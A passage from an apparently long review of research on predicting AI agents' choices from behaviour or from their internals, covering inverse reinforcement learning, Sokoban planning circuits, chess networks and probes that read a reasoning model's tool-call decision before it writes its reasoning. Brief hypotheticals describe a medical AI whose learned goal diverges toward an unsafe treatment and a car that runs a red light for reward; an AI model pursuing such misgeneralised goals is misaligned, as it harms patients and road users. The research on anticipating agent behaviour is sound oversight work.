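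Networks don't always encode variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's magnitude. As of 2025, they knew of no non-linearly encoded variable in a large pretrained language model. Linear maps are therefore a sensible place to start, but failing to find a variable with one doesn't prove that the variable is absent.

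Another remedy, testing the map on interventions that weren't used to fit it, is necessary but not sufficient. Sutter and colleagues' maps scored perfectly on held-out sentences in random networks, so a map can pass this test without revealing anything the network has learned.

A harder test is to try the map on a different kind of situation from the one used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the map with one set of names and tested it with a completely different set, accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general variable for their order. This test is the most informative of the three remedies, because an explanation of how a network works should still hold when the names change. It would also distinguish the feeder agent from its imitation. If we offered both a feeder with 20 units of food, the original would compare values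 as usual, while the imitation would have no entry for that amount in its table.

Success in new situations doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, since the feeder agent's two descriptions agree in every possible situation. The success also covers only the kinds of novelty that someone thought to test. Repeating the procedure on a network with random weights would be an easy additional check. If the match is equally good for that network, it isn't evidence about what training produced.

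### "It chose this because it values that"

The statement "it went left because it valued left more" is a testable claim about mechanism if, before running the test, we specify which activations carry the values and how to read them. The test can follow the account of causation that List uses, in which a mental state makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have taken the action without that state, and would still have taken it with that state in other, similar circumstances.

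In situation A, the feeder agent's preference for left meets both conditions. If we lower the value of left from 4 to 1, the agent goes right. If we keep the value at 4 but change units 1 and 2 from 5 and 1 to 8 and 4, the agent still goes left. The statement "it went left because unit 1 was at 5" fails both conditions, because the agent also goes left with the units at 8 and 4, and it goes right with them at 5 and 4. So the decision-level explanation is better here, even though the units carry out all of the computation.

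Control is also possible below the decision level. List quotes the philosopher John Campbell's view that the physical level contains no variables that systematically control human actions. That may be true of brains, but it is false of the feeder agent. Lowering unit 1 from 5 to 2, with everything else the same, also sends the agent right.

In a large network, the answer will often be a matter of degree. Where Esakkiraja and colleagues' steering flipped most decisions to call a tool, we can fairly say that the model usually calls the tool because of whatever the steered direction represents. The direction was at most a minor influence in cases where steering flipped few decisions, at least at the strengths they tried.

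The system's design affects how much work the test takes. MuZero's value estimates are a labelled part of the program, so researchers know where to intervene. A chatbot deployed without its reward model has no such part. It may have learned an internal estimate of value, or it may have learned to produce the favoured replies directly. The explanation "it apologised because it values politeness" becomes a claim about the chatbot's mechanism only when someone proposes where the chatbot represents that value and tests the proposal.

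Even a successful test can leave it unclear whether a result concerns values or beliefs. The agent whose third unit can't go above 5 could be described as underestimating large amounts of food on the right, or as not caring about food there beyond 5 units. Swapping activations can't settle this, because both descriptions use the same units and predict the same choices. Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a network follows an algorithm except on one input. A more complicated algorithm would fit the network perfectly, but then nothing it did would count as a mistake. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may be the better explanation if the larger system treats the odd result as an error and tends to correct it. By that standard, the agent underestimates food if it adjusts after finding more than it expected, and is indifferent if it doesn't.

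Without any such test, "it values that" is only a summary of behaviour, though it may be a very good one. The description "it values food and dislikes danger" correctly predicts all 10,000 choices of the agent with the table, although nothing inside the agent corresponds to either value. Using the summary to predict behaviour in a new situation or after a change to the agent is risky. For example, editing a single entry in the table would make the agent choose the worse feeder in one situation and leave its other 9,999 choices unchanged.

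## Predicting choices from behaviour alone

Inspecting an agent's computation helps with prediction only if it predicts better than watching what the agent does. The simplest way to predict from behaviour is behavioural cloning, in which a researcher records the agent's actions in many situations and trains a second network to produce the same actions. This can work very well in situations like the recorded ones, but the recordings may not show which features of those situations determined the agent's actions. Many researchers therefore try to infer the agent's goal, so that they can predict how it will pursue that goal in new situations.

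### Inferring a reward from choices

Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would make observed behaviour optimal or close to it. According to Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, researchers often prefer this to copying the policy because a reward usually takes much less space to describe, and it still applies when the environment changes.

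However, different rewards can lead to the same choices. Suppose a delivery robot can reach a customer by road or by a longer route across a grassy park, and always takes the road. One observer thinks it loses a point for every minute of travel, and another thinks it loses a point for every minute on grass. If the city then opens a shortcut across a lawn, the first observer will predict that the robot takes the shortcut, and the second will predict that it stays on the road.

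| Route | Minutes | Minutes on grass | Reward if it wants to save time | Reward if it wants to avoid grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Park | 8 | 4 | −8 | −4 |
| Lawn (new) | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |

Both rewards explain every trip so far, and a thousand more trips without the shortcut wouldn't show which one the robot is optimising. Once the shortcut opens, a robot optimising to save time will cross the lawn, while one optimising to avoid grass will stay on the road.

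Watching the robot's next trip would answer the question. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that if an agent always acts optimally, observing it in a wide enough range of environments reveals its rewards except for differences that don't affect its choices. For example, doubling all three rewards in a column never changes which route is best. But someone has to create those environments, and people often can't safely set up the choices they most want to predict.

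### Agents that may be irrational

Researchers often allow for an agent's mistakes by assuming that it follows a softmax rule. This treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose a chess player falls for the same trap ten games in a row. If the player values the good move more than the bad one, and the difference is twice the softmax temperature, the rule gives the bad move a 12% chance each time. Ten bad moves in a row are then almost 500 million times less likely than they would be for a player with the opposite preference, so an observer who assumes the softmax rule would conclude that the player wants to lose.

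Mindermann and Armstrong asked what we can infer if we assume nothing about how the agent makes mistakes. They describe an agent as a reward R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The observer knows the whole policy π and looks for a pair that satisfies

p(R) = π

Every possible reward passes this test, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π.

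It seems natural to choose the simplest pair, but Mindermann and Armstrong showed that this doesn't help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Consider the feeder agent, which we described as valuing food minus danger and picking the higher value. Three other explanations fit its policy:

- It wants nothing, and its planner outputs the same policy whatever the reward.
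- It wants to do exactly what it does in each situation, and succeeds.
- It wants danger and dislikes food, and always picks the option it likes least.

Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π. The first two explanations need little more information than that, so no rival can be much simpler. The last only adds two minus signs to our original description, so it is about as simple as that description.

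Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that a reasonable account of a person's wants and biases would be more complex than these absurd ones. For instance, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture, and the rest of their argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

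Despite this result, an observer who knows the whole policy can predict every action in that environment. The original and reversed explanations of the feeder agent also give the same predictions for any new pair of feeders. The difference between them matters to someone who wants to help the agent, or if its planner changes. If the agent became better at getting what it wants, we would expect it to avoid danger under one explanation and seek it under the other.

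Looking inside the agent would give us evidence against the explanation that it wants nothing, because its activations encode a value for each side. It might not rule out the reversed explanation, since we could read the same activations as measuring how much the agent dislikes each side.

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, make such assumptions explicit. They choose a formula for the planner with adjustable settings for limits such as inflexible decisions and biased beliefs, then fit those settings to behaviour. The results are easy to interpret, but their accuracy depends on how well the formula describes the planner.

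### Ruling out a choice

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can predict under much stronger assumptions. They assume that the agent acts as if it has a causal model of its world and always picks the option with the highest expected utility under that model. The agent has learned the exact effects of each option in training. The observer has also seen those effects and knows the agent's utility, which ranges from 0 to 1. The observer then tries to predict what the agent will do after the environment changes.

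The prediction depends on the preference gap between two options:

Δ = expected utility of A − expected utility of B

Both expectations come from the agent's own model after the change. If Δ is above zero in every model that fits the observations, the agent will not choose B.

One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, with a utility of 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. In training, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. All of these patients recover under treatment A and half of them recover under treatment B, which is 40% and 20% of all patients, respectively. The developers want to use the AI for people who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure.

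For the 60% whose blood pressure was unhealthy, the AI has never seen how either treatment works once the drug has corrected it. It could believe that either treatment would then help any share of them, from none to all. It might therefore expect A to work for between 40% and 100% of patients, and B for between 20% and 80%. The gap between A and B could be anywhere from 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so we can't rule out either choice.

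With different numbers, the same reasoning can exclude an unsafe treatment. Suppose 90% of patients in training already have healthy blood pressure. Those among them who recover make up 80% of all patients under A, but only 20% under B, the unsafe treatment.

| | Original example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with healthy blood pressure in training | 40% | 90% |
| Success the AI may expect from A | 40% to 100% | 80% to 90% |
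| Success the AI may expect from B | 20% to 80% | 20% to 30% |
| Preference gap, A over B | −0.4 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Choice we can rule out | None | B |

If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, we can rule out B when A's lead among familiar cases is larger than the share of unfamiliar cases. The original example doesn't meet this condition, because the lead is 20 percentage points and 60% of cases are unfamiliar. The second example does, with a lead of 60 points and only 10% of cases unfamiliar.

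These bounds are the best possible. Whenever they don't exclude a choice, Bellot and colleagues can construct a model that fits every observation and in which the agent would make that choice. Observations from additional environments can narrow the range. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, any gap from −1 to 1 is possible, and no amount of earlier behaviour rules out a choice.

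The assumption that we know the agent's utility is probably the hardest to defend, because training may give an agent a goal that only resembles the intended one. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI with its own concept of recovery, which applies to at least 90% of the patients we would count as recovered. In the original example, this lowers the bound on the gap from −0.4 to −0.64. In the second example, the same reasoning lowers it from 0.5 to −0.28, so we can no longer rule out that the AI chooses B, the unsafe treatment. The AI might count all of B's failures as recoveries, since we assumed nothing about how it judges those patients. If we also assume that it counts at most 10% of failures as recoveries, the bound rises to 0.35 and we can exclude B again.

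Even when we know the agent's utility function, this method rules out an unsafe choice only if the choice also has low utility for the agent. If the car earns more reward by running a red light, we would predict by the same reasoning that it runs the light.

### What the agent's model would add

Bellot and colleagues' original medical example has two models that agree on everything observed in training. After the change, one predicts that A will succeed 80% of the time and B 20%, while the other predicts 40% for A and 80% for B. An observer who could tell which model the AI uses would know which option it would choose.

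Partial knowledge of the AI's model could be enough to predict its choice. Suppose an inspection showed only that, in this model, no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. The AI would then expect patients whose blood pressure the drug corrects to respond like those who were already healthy. It would expect A to work every time and B half the time, so the gap would be exactly 0.5 and the AI would choose A. Bellot and colleagues analyse a weaker assumption, under which the two groups respond alike only among patients who share some further characteristic, and show that it also tightens the bounds.

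This is a strong theoretical argument for inspecting internals, although more than one account of the mechanism may fit the internal data too. The theorems also allow for every model consistent with the data, however contrived. Training probably makes some of these models more likely than others, so real agents may be easier to predict than the bounds suggest.

### Agents as short programs

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others’ Minds as Code*, predicted agents without inferring goals or beliefs. They reasoned that much everyday behaviour follows routines, such as waiting for a green light and then going. Their method, ROTE, gives a language model a record of an agent's recent moves and has it write many short Python programs that might have produced them. It then weights each program by how well it fits:

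weight ∝ prior × product of the probabilities it gave to the observed actions

Each program predicts one action per step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. With six possible actions and ε at 0.1, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.02, so each mistake makes the weight 45 times smaller than a correct prediction would have. ROTE combines the weighted programs to predict the next action.

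Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where agents can move around and carry coloured blocks. Some agents followed one of ten hand-written scripts, such as patrolling the walls, and others were controlled by people. They also tested whether ROTE could predict which of 19 tools a simulated household robot, run by a language model, would use next. They compared ROTE with other methods, including AutoToM, which infers beliefs and goals, and asking a language model directly for the next action.

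| Predicted agent | ROTE | Language model asked directly | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several steps | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People, several steps | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Household robot, one step | 54% | 33% | 5% |

ROTE also beat behavioural cloning in all three settings. When Jha and colleagues moved a scripted agent to a new grid and reused the old programs unchanged, ROTE's accuracy fell but stayed above that of the other methods. They then asked 25 people to predict other players' moves, and ROTE did about as well as the people overall. It was better at predicting repetitive routines, such as moving up and down, but worse at predicting goal-directed behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

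The grid-world tests favour this method, because the scripted agents were short programs and the human players were told to act out similar scripts. Even so, ROTE was wrong about people's actions two times in three, while guessing at random among six actions would be wrong five times in six. The comparison with AutoToM is weak evidence against inferring goals. AutoToM scored zero with two of the three language models, which suggests it wasn't working properly with them.

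### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to predict people's choices across a much wider range of tasks. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contain over ten million choices by about 60,000 people. They tested the resulting model, Centaur, on participants they had left out of training.

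The measure was the negative log-likelihood, −log P, where P is the probability a model gave to the participant's actual choice. Centaur averaged 0.44, a typical probability of 64%. Psychologists' specialised models averaged 0.56 (57%) and the original Llama 0.58 (56%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

Centaur also did well on some unfamiliar tasks. When a game's story changed from spaceships to magic carpets, its typical probability was 60%, against 54% for a specialised model. No training experiment had three options, but in a gambling task that did, Centaur reached 66% and the specialised model 38%, barely better than guessing. In logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had excluded from training altogether, Centaur reached only 19%, against Llama's 15%.

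In these tests, Centaur received each participant's earlier choices before predicting the next one. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain how this can make a poor model score well. For example, a participant might keep playing the better of two slot machines and switch soon after the machines swap their odds. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice would be wrong only once, when the participant switches. But if the rule had to play the game by itself, it would never switch.

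Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play such a game using its own earlier choices. The two machines' chances of winning, 80% and 20%, swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched away from the machine that had become worse. Llama was less accurate at predicting single choices in this game but switched more convincingly. The comparison was with a simulated learner, not with people. In a card-sorting test from outside Centaur's training, in which a hidden rule changes without warning, a specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur and also played more like people.

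Binz and colleagues had run similar simulations with more favourable results. In a task that varies how many choices remain, Centaur scored about as many points as people did (54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur, unlike people, didn't adjust its choices to how many remained. Both findings can be true because different patterns of choices can produce similar average scores. The pattern matters more than the average for predicting a person's choices several steps ahead.

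Centaur's accuracy may also come partly from cues unrelated to the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on four tasks after removing the instructions or replacing them with an order to always answer "J". It still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, and on two of them it did so when given only the list of earlier choices. It predicted best with the original text, so it made some use of the context.

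Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions. The false order is weak evidence for this, because the transcript showed a participant who plainly wasn't obeying it, and a good predictor should take that into account. The results with bare lists of choices are stronger evidence, because they show that Centaur can outperform a psychological theory just by picking up people's habits of repeating or alternating their answers. This is a legitimate way to predict, but it may fail when a new task disrupts those habits.

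Critics quoted in *Science* (2025) also pointed out that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and gave superhuman reaction times. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) found Centaur's simulations useful for developing theories about a task that was similar to its training data and involved independent choices without feedback. It recommends turning to human participants as tasks become less similar to that data.

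Predictors that use only behaviour are already strong in familiar situations, so a method that reads the agent's internals may have little room to improve on them. It can help more in new situations, where several goals or models of the world may fit everything the agent has done. A confident forecast then depends on an assumption about which of them the agent has, and inspecting its internals is one way to test that assumption.

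## Experiments on small game-playing agents

Puzzle games are good for measuring how much an agent's internals improve predictions based on its behaviour, because researchers can train the agent themselves, record every activation and replay any situation. Many researchers use Sokoban, in which a player moves up, down, left or right through a small maze and pushes boxes by walking into them. In the usual version, the playable area is eight squares by eight, and the player has to get four boxes onto four targets.

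The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. A single mistake can therefore make a level unsolvable long before the consequences show. Putting the nearest box on the nearest target may also block the way for another box. For boards of unlimited size, deciding whether a level has a solution is PSPACE-complete, and no known method can do this quickly in every case. The agents typically earn 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box they put on a target, and lose 0.1 for every step.

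### Reading a plan or simulating the agent

Chung and colleagues trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban, then trained other networks to predict each agent's next five actions. Some predictors received only the current board and action, while others also received part of the agent's inner state, which took a different form for each agent.

| Agent | How it chooses | What the predictor received |
|---|---|---|
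| MuZero | Searches imagined moves, using learned rewards and values | The line of play the search visited most |
| Thinker | Learns for itself how to use a model of the world | All the lines of play it imagined |
| DRC | Has no separate model of the world, but runs its layers several times per move | Its activations |
| IMPALA | Shows no sign of planning | The activations of one late layer |

After being trained on 50,000 recorded moves, the predictor for MuZero got all five actions right 40% of the time without the plan and 87% with it. If the five actions were independent and equally predictable, accuracy per action would have risen from 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The activations of DRC and IMPALA moderately improved the action predictions, but didn't help predict whether the agent would step on a marked tile.

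MuZero's result is impressive, but it required almost no interpretation because MuZero's designers built the agent to produce plans as lists of moves. The gain for DRC isn't clear evidence that DRC stores a plan, because IMPALA's activations also helped prediction, and IMPALA apparently doesn't plan.

Chung and colleagues also ran DRC and IMPALA for five steps inside a world model, a network trained to imitate the environment. Predictions of both actions and the marked tile were even better when based on these simulations than when based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans. The world model was nearly perfect, so the agents behaved in it much as they did in the real game.

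The researchers then made accurate world models harder to learn in three separate experiments, by shrinking the model, replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, or displaying the player up to one square from its true position. Action predictions generally lost less accuracy when they relied on plans than on simulation. One likely reason is that MuZero's search depends mainly on good estimates of rewards and values, not exact boards. Neither method was consistently more robust for predictions about the marked tile.

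Chung and colleagues simulated only DRC and IMPALA and read plans only from MuZero and Thinker, so this comparison doesn't show which method would work better on the same agent. MuZero's plan is also itself a short simulation. Still, simulation seems the obvious choice for a board game, where the world is easy to model. It seems much less promising for a self-driving car, whose simulator would have to predict realistic camera images.

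### Decoding a plan that nobody designed

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside a DRC agent's network. Nobody chose how the network would store a plan, if it has one. Their DRC agent has three layers, which it runs three times per move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers that lines up with the board.

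They guessed that the agent stores, for every square, which way it will next push a box off that square and from which side it will next step onto the square. Each of these can be up, down, left, right or never. They recorded 3,000 games, labelled each square with what later happened there, and trained linear probes to predict each label from a layer's 32 numbers at that square.

These probes did far better than similar probes that received the raw board. That baseline is weak because a linear probe given only one square or a small patch can't compute a route across the board. The comparison therefore shows that the network had already computed much of the route, but it doesn't show that an observer with a better predictor would need the activations.

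When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes the agent dropped a route that turned out to be blocked, or switched a box to a different target. The decoded plans became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before acting.

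Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses these plans by building levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the activations on the short route and a direction vector to those at the start of the long one. In the last layer, this made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random vectors of similar size. The weakest result was for boxes in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5% for random vectors.

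This is good evidence that the plans affect behaviour, but the levels were simple and handmade. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a tougher test in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, using standard difficult levels and a DRC agent with 1.29 million parameters. Their probe for box movements identified about 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. Editing the activations to favour a different direction had the intended effect 49% of the time on average, or 82.5% when they counted a success if any of the three other directions worked. For the agent's own movements, these figures were only 7% and 21%, although that probe was also a fairly good predictor.

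Taufeeque and colleagues also used the probes to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. The accuracy of its decoded plan improved about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other games. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. The agent is apparently gaining time to compute before it makes a push that it can't undo, although it looks lost to someone watching the game.

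### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights that produce these plans in the same network. They didn't need probes, because many individual channels, which they call path channels, each represent one direction of movement. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high number on a square means a box there will go right. Of the network's 96 channels, 20 represent the movements of boxes, 10 represent the agent's movements, and 29 combine several directions.

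The network updates the channels using kernels, which are small tables of weights. A kernel computes a square's new value from the old values of that square and its neighbours, and the network applies the same kernel everywhere on the board. Planning works roughly as follows:

1. The first layers detect the boxes, the targets and the agent, and activate path channels on and around them.
2. Plan-extension kernels spread this activation one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Weaker kernels pass activation between channels for different directions, which allows a route to turn.
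3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation. The same kernels spread it back along a blocked route, which erases the end of the route and lets another one grow.
4. If two routes leave a square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.
5. The box's route determines where the agent must walk. Other channels then pick out the move at the agent's current square, and the final layers turn it into an action.

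Suppose a box on square 1 of a corridor has its target on square 7, so the agent must push it right from each of squares 1 to 6. The "box right" channel might start with squares 1 and 6 active. In an idealised version of the process, the first update activates squares 2 and 5, and the second activates squares 3 and 4, completing the route. Extending the route from the box alone would take five updates.

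One box may need to be pushed right from a square before another is pushed down from it. The network handles this with separate long-term channels for moves about 10 to 50 steps away. Until the first push is over, its channel suppresses the short-term channel for the second push. The suppression then ends, and the second push passes into its short-term channel.

The pruning step is easiest to see in a level where the backward route ran into a wall. Negative values spread back from the wall, and the network switched to a different turn at an earlier junction. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through it. They repeated this edit on cases from 512 levels, and it prevented the expected pruning 85% of the time in long-term channels and 49% in short-term ones.

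### Testing the account

If the path channels hold the plan, the agent should do badly without the information they store. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6% of its original value, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The difference in group size doesn't fully explain this gap, because random sets of 37 path channels still gave a reduction of 41.3%.

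They then edited channels to make the agent take a different action, and counted a success if any alternative action worked.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, after the network spreads it across the grid | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Routes of boxes and agent | 88.1% |
| Routes of boxes only | 86.3% |
| Routes of agent only | 53.2% |

The first two results are the least surprising, because those channels come just before the output and hold little except the next move. The 88.1% for routes is more informative, because it means editing the plan usually changes the action. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the low score for the agent's own route to moments when the agent is pushing a box and the box's route determines the action.

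A good account of a mechanism should also help with situations outside the agent's training. The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls, and it failed a particular level when Taufeeque and colleagues enlarged it to 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. It failed because activation in the path channels faded as a route grew, and routes died out after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by a constant, the agent solved the 40-by-40 version. They give the constant as 1.4 in their main text, but in their detailed results the agent succeeds at 1.2 and its plan gets stuck in a loop at 1.4. The modified agent still failed on much larger levels.

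The agent usually takes the shortest route. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether it prefers short routes by setting its starting activations so that a 13-step route and a 7-step route were each two squares from completion. The agent took the 13-step route. When the long route needed three more squares and the short one needed two, it took the short one. The network seems to select whichever route connects first, which in ordinary play is generally the shortest, so a preference for short routes summarises the agent's behaviour very well but does not accurately describe its mechanism.

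Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels resemble a value function, because targets raise their activations, obstacles lower them and the network selects the most strongly activated route. On this basis they call the agent a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The resemblance is loose, because each extra step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so a true value function would be lower for longer routes, but the path activations don't reflect length.

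### What stayed unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. The labels for the other channels are also incomplete. When the researchers reconstructed activations from the visible board and the agent's future moves, the correlation with the real ones averaged 0.66 for box channels, 0.51 for agent channels and 0.40 for the unlabelled channels. They consider these figures lower bounds, because their simple reconstruction left out information such as routes that the network computes and then discards.

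Two gaps in the account matter more for prediction. The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, and the account doesn't explain when it switches. Moving the agent one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape can also change which plan the agent follows, for no apparent reason. Someone who understands how the network builds routes would still have to run it to learn which box it will push next.

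The general design seems stable. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points and found path channels and plan-extension kernels in all of them. However, they labelled those channels with an automatic method that agreed only moderately well with their manual labels on the original network.

### Broad outcomes and exact events

*Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (Hayes, 2026) studies agents that receive only partial, noisy information, whereas Sokoban agents see the whole board and play a game without chance. The environment is a seven-by-seven grid with three pieces of food and three threats, and the agents have 40 steps to eat all the food before their energy runs out. Some are recurrent networks, which carry activations over from one step to the next. Others are spiking networks, whose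 units send brief pulses, somewhat like neurons.

Probes on activations from early in an episode predicted whether the agent would finish safely and efficiently, with an AUROC between 0.715 and 0.802 depending on the agent. Predictions of specific events within the next five steps were much weaker, with AUROCs of 0.648 for eating, 0.602 for reaching food and 0.577 for hitting a threat. Hayes concludes that the activations represent broad conditions, such as drifting towards failure, better than they represent exact events.

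The advantage for broad outcomes could also have a simpler explanation. Hayes tested the agents in ten versions of the world, and the best success rate ranged from 98% in the easiest to zero in the hardest. A probe could therefore predict success fairly well just by detecting which version the agent was in.

It is also unclear how much the internals added. Averaged over agents, a probe given only the agent's observations predicted success with an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.760 for internal dynamics. The best predictor, at 0.841, was a fading record of recent observations that Hayes had built into the agents' inputs. Anyone with the same observations could compute this record without looking inside the network.

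Disrupting the agents showed that they depend on some of these mechanisms. Removing the record of recent observations lowered the success rate by 31 percentage points, and stopping the spiking units from retaining their state lowered it by 45. Hayes points out that a damaged agent can become easier to predict if it keeps failing in the same way, so a high probe score doesn't mean the agent is working well.

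### What carries over to larger agents

The Sokoban researchers had advantages that they would not have with most larger agents. Sokoban has only four actions, and anyone who knows the rules can guess that a plan will consist of directions assigned to squares. DRC's channels also line up with the board, so researchers know where to look for each part of the plan. A language model that manages someone's email has no such grid, and nobody has a complete list of the steps its plans might contain.

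Sokoban's simplicity also limits what we can learn about prediction from these experiments. Running a copy of the agent in a copy of the game gives its next 50 moves exactly, in very little time. Reading path channels was more useful for explaining and repairing failures. Nobody has yet tested whether path channels predict this agent better than a strong predictor that sees only the board.

Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a second game, a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still an open question whether agents in general learn to plan this way.

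AI systems might be able to do some of the work of looking for plans. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it forms plans, without showing them Bush and colleagues' results. On average, the group recovered 75.8% of the original findings. It was better at training probes than at changing the agent's behaviour, and it missed that the agent plans from both ends. The underlying models may have been trained on Bush and colleagues' 2025 paper, but other research systems built on the same or similar models recovered only 6% to 19% of the findings, so memory alone probably doesn't explain the result. The research agents also knew from the question what to look for, and working that out is a large part of the problem with an unfamiliar system.

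Chess is a harder test. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with search, but the network plays far better than most people even without search. Erik Jenner and colleagues showed in 2024 that the network represents future moves internally. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this look-ahead varies greatly with the position. An observer who can read the network's plan in one position therefore can't assume that this will be possible in another.

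A plan that can be read from a network's activations may also fail to determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed activations from Leela's intermediate layers into the part of the network that selects moves, to see what Leela would play if the later layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer's activations produced the winning move but the full network chose another. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but the last layers overrode its result, usually replacing a sacrifice or other forcing move with a quieter one.

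When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from safe play, it found the winning move in 71.7% of these puzzles. The network also has an output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of the puzzles, this estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose. Someone predicting the network's choice from either its look-ahead or this estimate would have predicted the wrong move.

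## Experiments that read a language model's decision before it acts

A chess network such as Leela's chooses its move in one pass through its layers, but a language model that reasons in text may write several hundred words before it acts. Researchers can therefore read its activations at many points and test when its action becomes predictable. The timing is evidence about whether the written reasoning produces the action or merely accompanies it. Neuroscientists have debated a similar question about brain signals that precede a person's reported choice.

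### From a request to an action

Esakkiraja and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, the request "play baby Shark" and only one tool, which sets the volume. The model could call the tool anyway or explain that it had no way to play music.

The model first processes every token of the request and of the tool's description. Each layer updates a list of activations for each token, and the model uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, the model processes it, and this repeats. A reasoning model first writes a passage of reasoning that ends with a special marker, and the tokens after the marker form its reply or its tool call. While writing each token, the model can use the stored activations of all earlier tokens, so a conclusion can pass from an early step to a later one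 even if the model never writes it down.

Esakkiraja and colleagues read a model's activations just before the first reasoning token, at several points during the reasoning, and at its end. At the first point, the activations depend only on the request. Later activations also depend on the reasoning so far, including the random draws that selected its tokens. A probe at the first point cannot predict the results of those draws.

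### Predicting a tool call before the reasoning starts

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests. In the first, When2Call, a tool call is the right response to about 57% of requests. For the rest, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or report that its tools can't help. The second, from the BFCL benchmark, mixes simple requests that the available tools can handle with requests that they can't. For each combination of model and test set, the best linear probe predicted whether the model would call a tool before it began reasoning. The probe's AUROC exceeded 0.90 in all four combinations and 0.95 in three.

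The probes' scores dropped noticeably about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. In over 80% of cases, the prediction before the reasoning matched the one at the end. The drop might mean that the model reconsiders, or it could come from the method. Activations early in the reasoning may mostly encode the words being written, while information about the action stays at the request's tokens, where the model can still use it.

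Scores this high imply that the request determines most of these outcomes. If half of the requests led to a call with 50% probability, a quarter always did, and a quarter never did, even the best possible prediction from the activations would reach an AUROC of only 0.875. But if the request determines the outcome, someone who reads only the request may also be able to predict it.

### A decision or a property of the request

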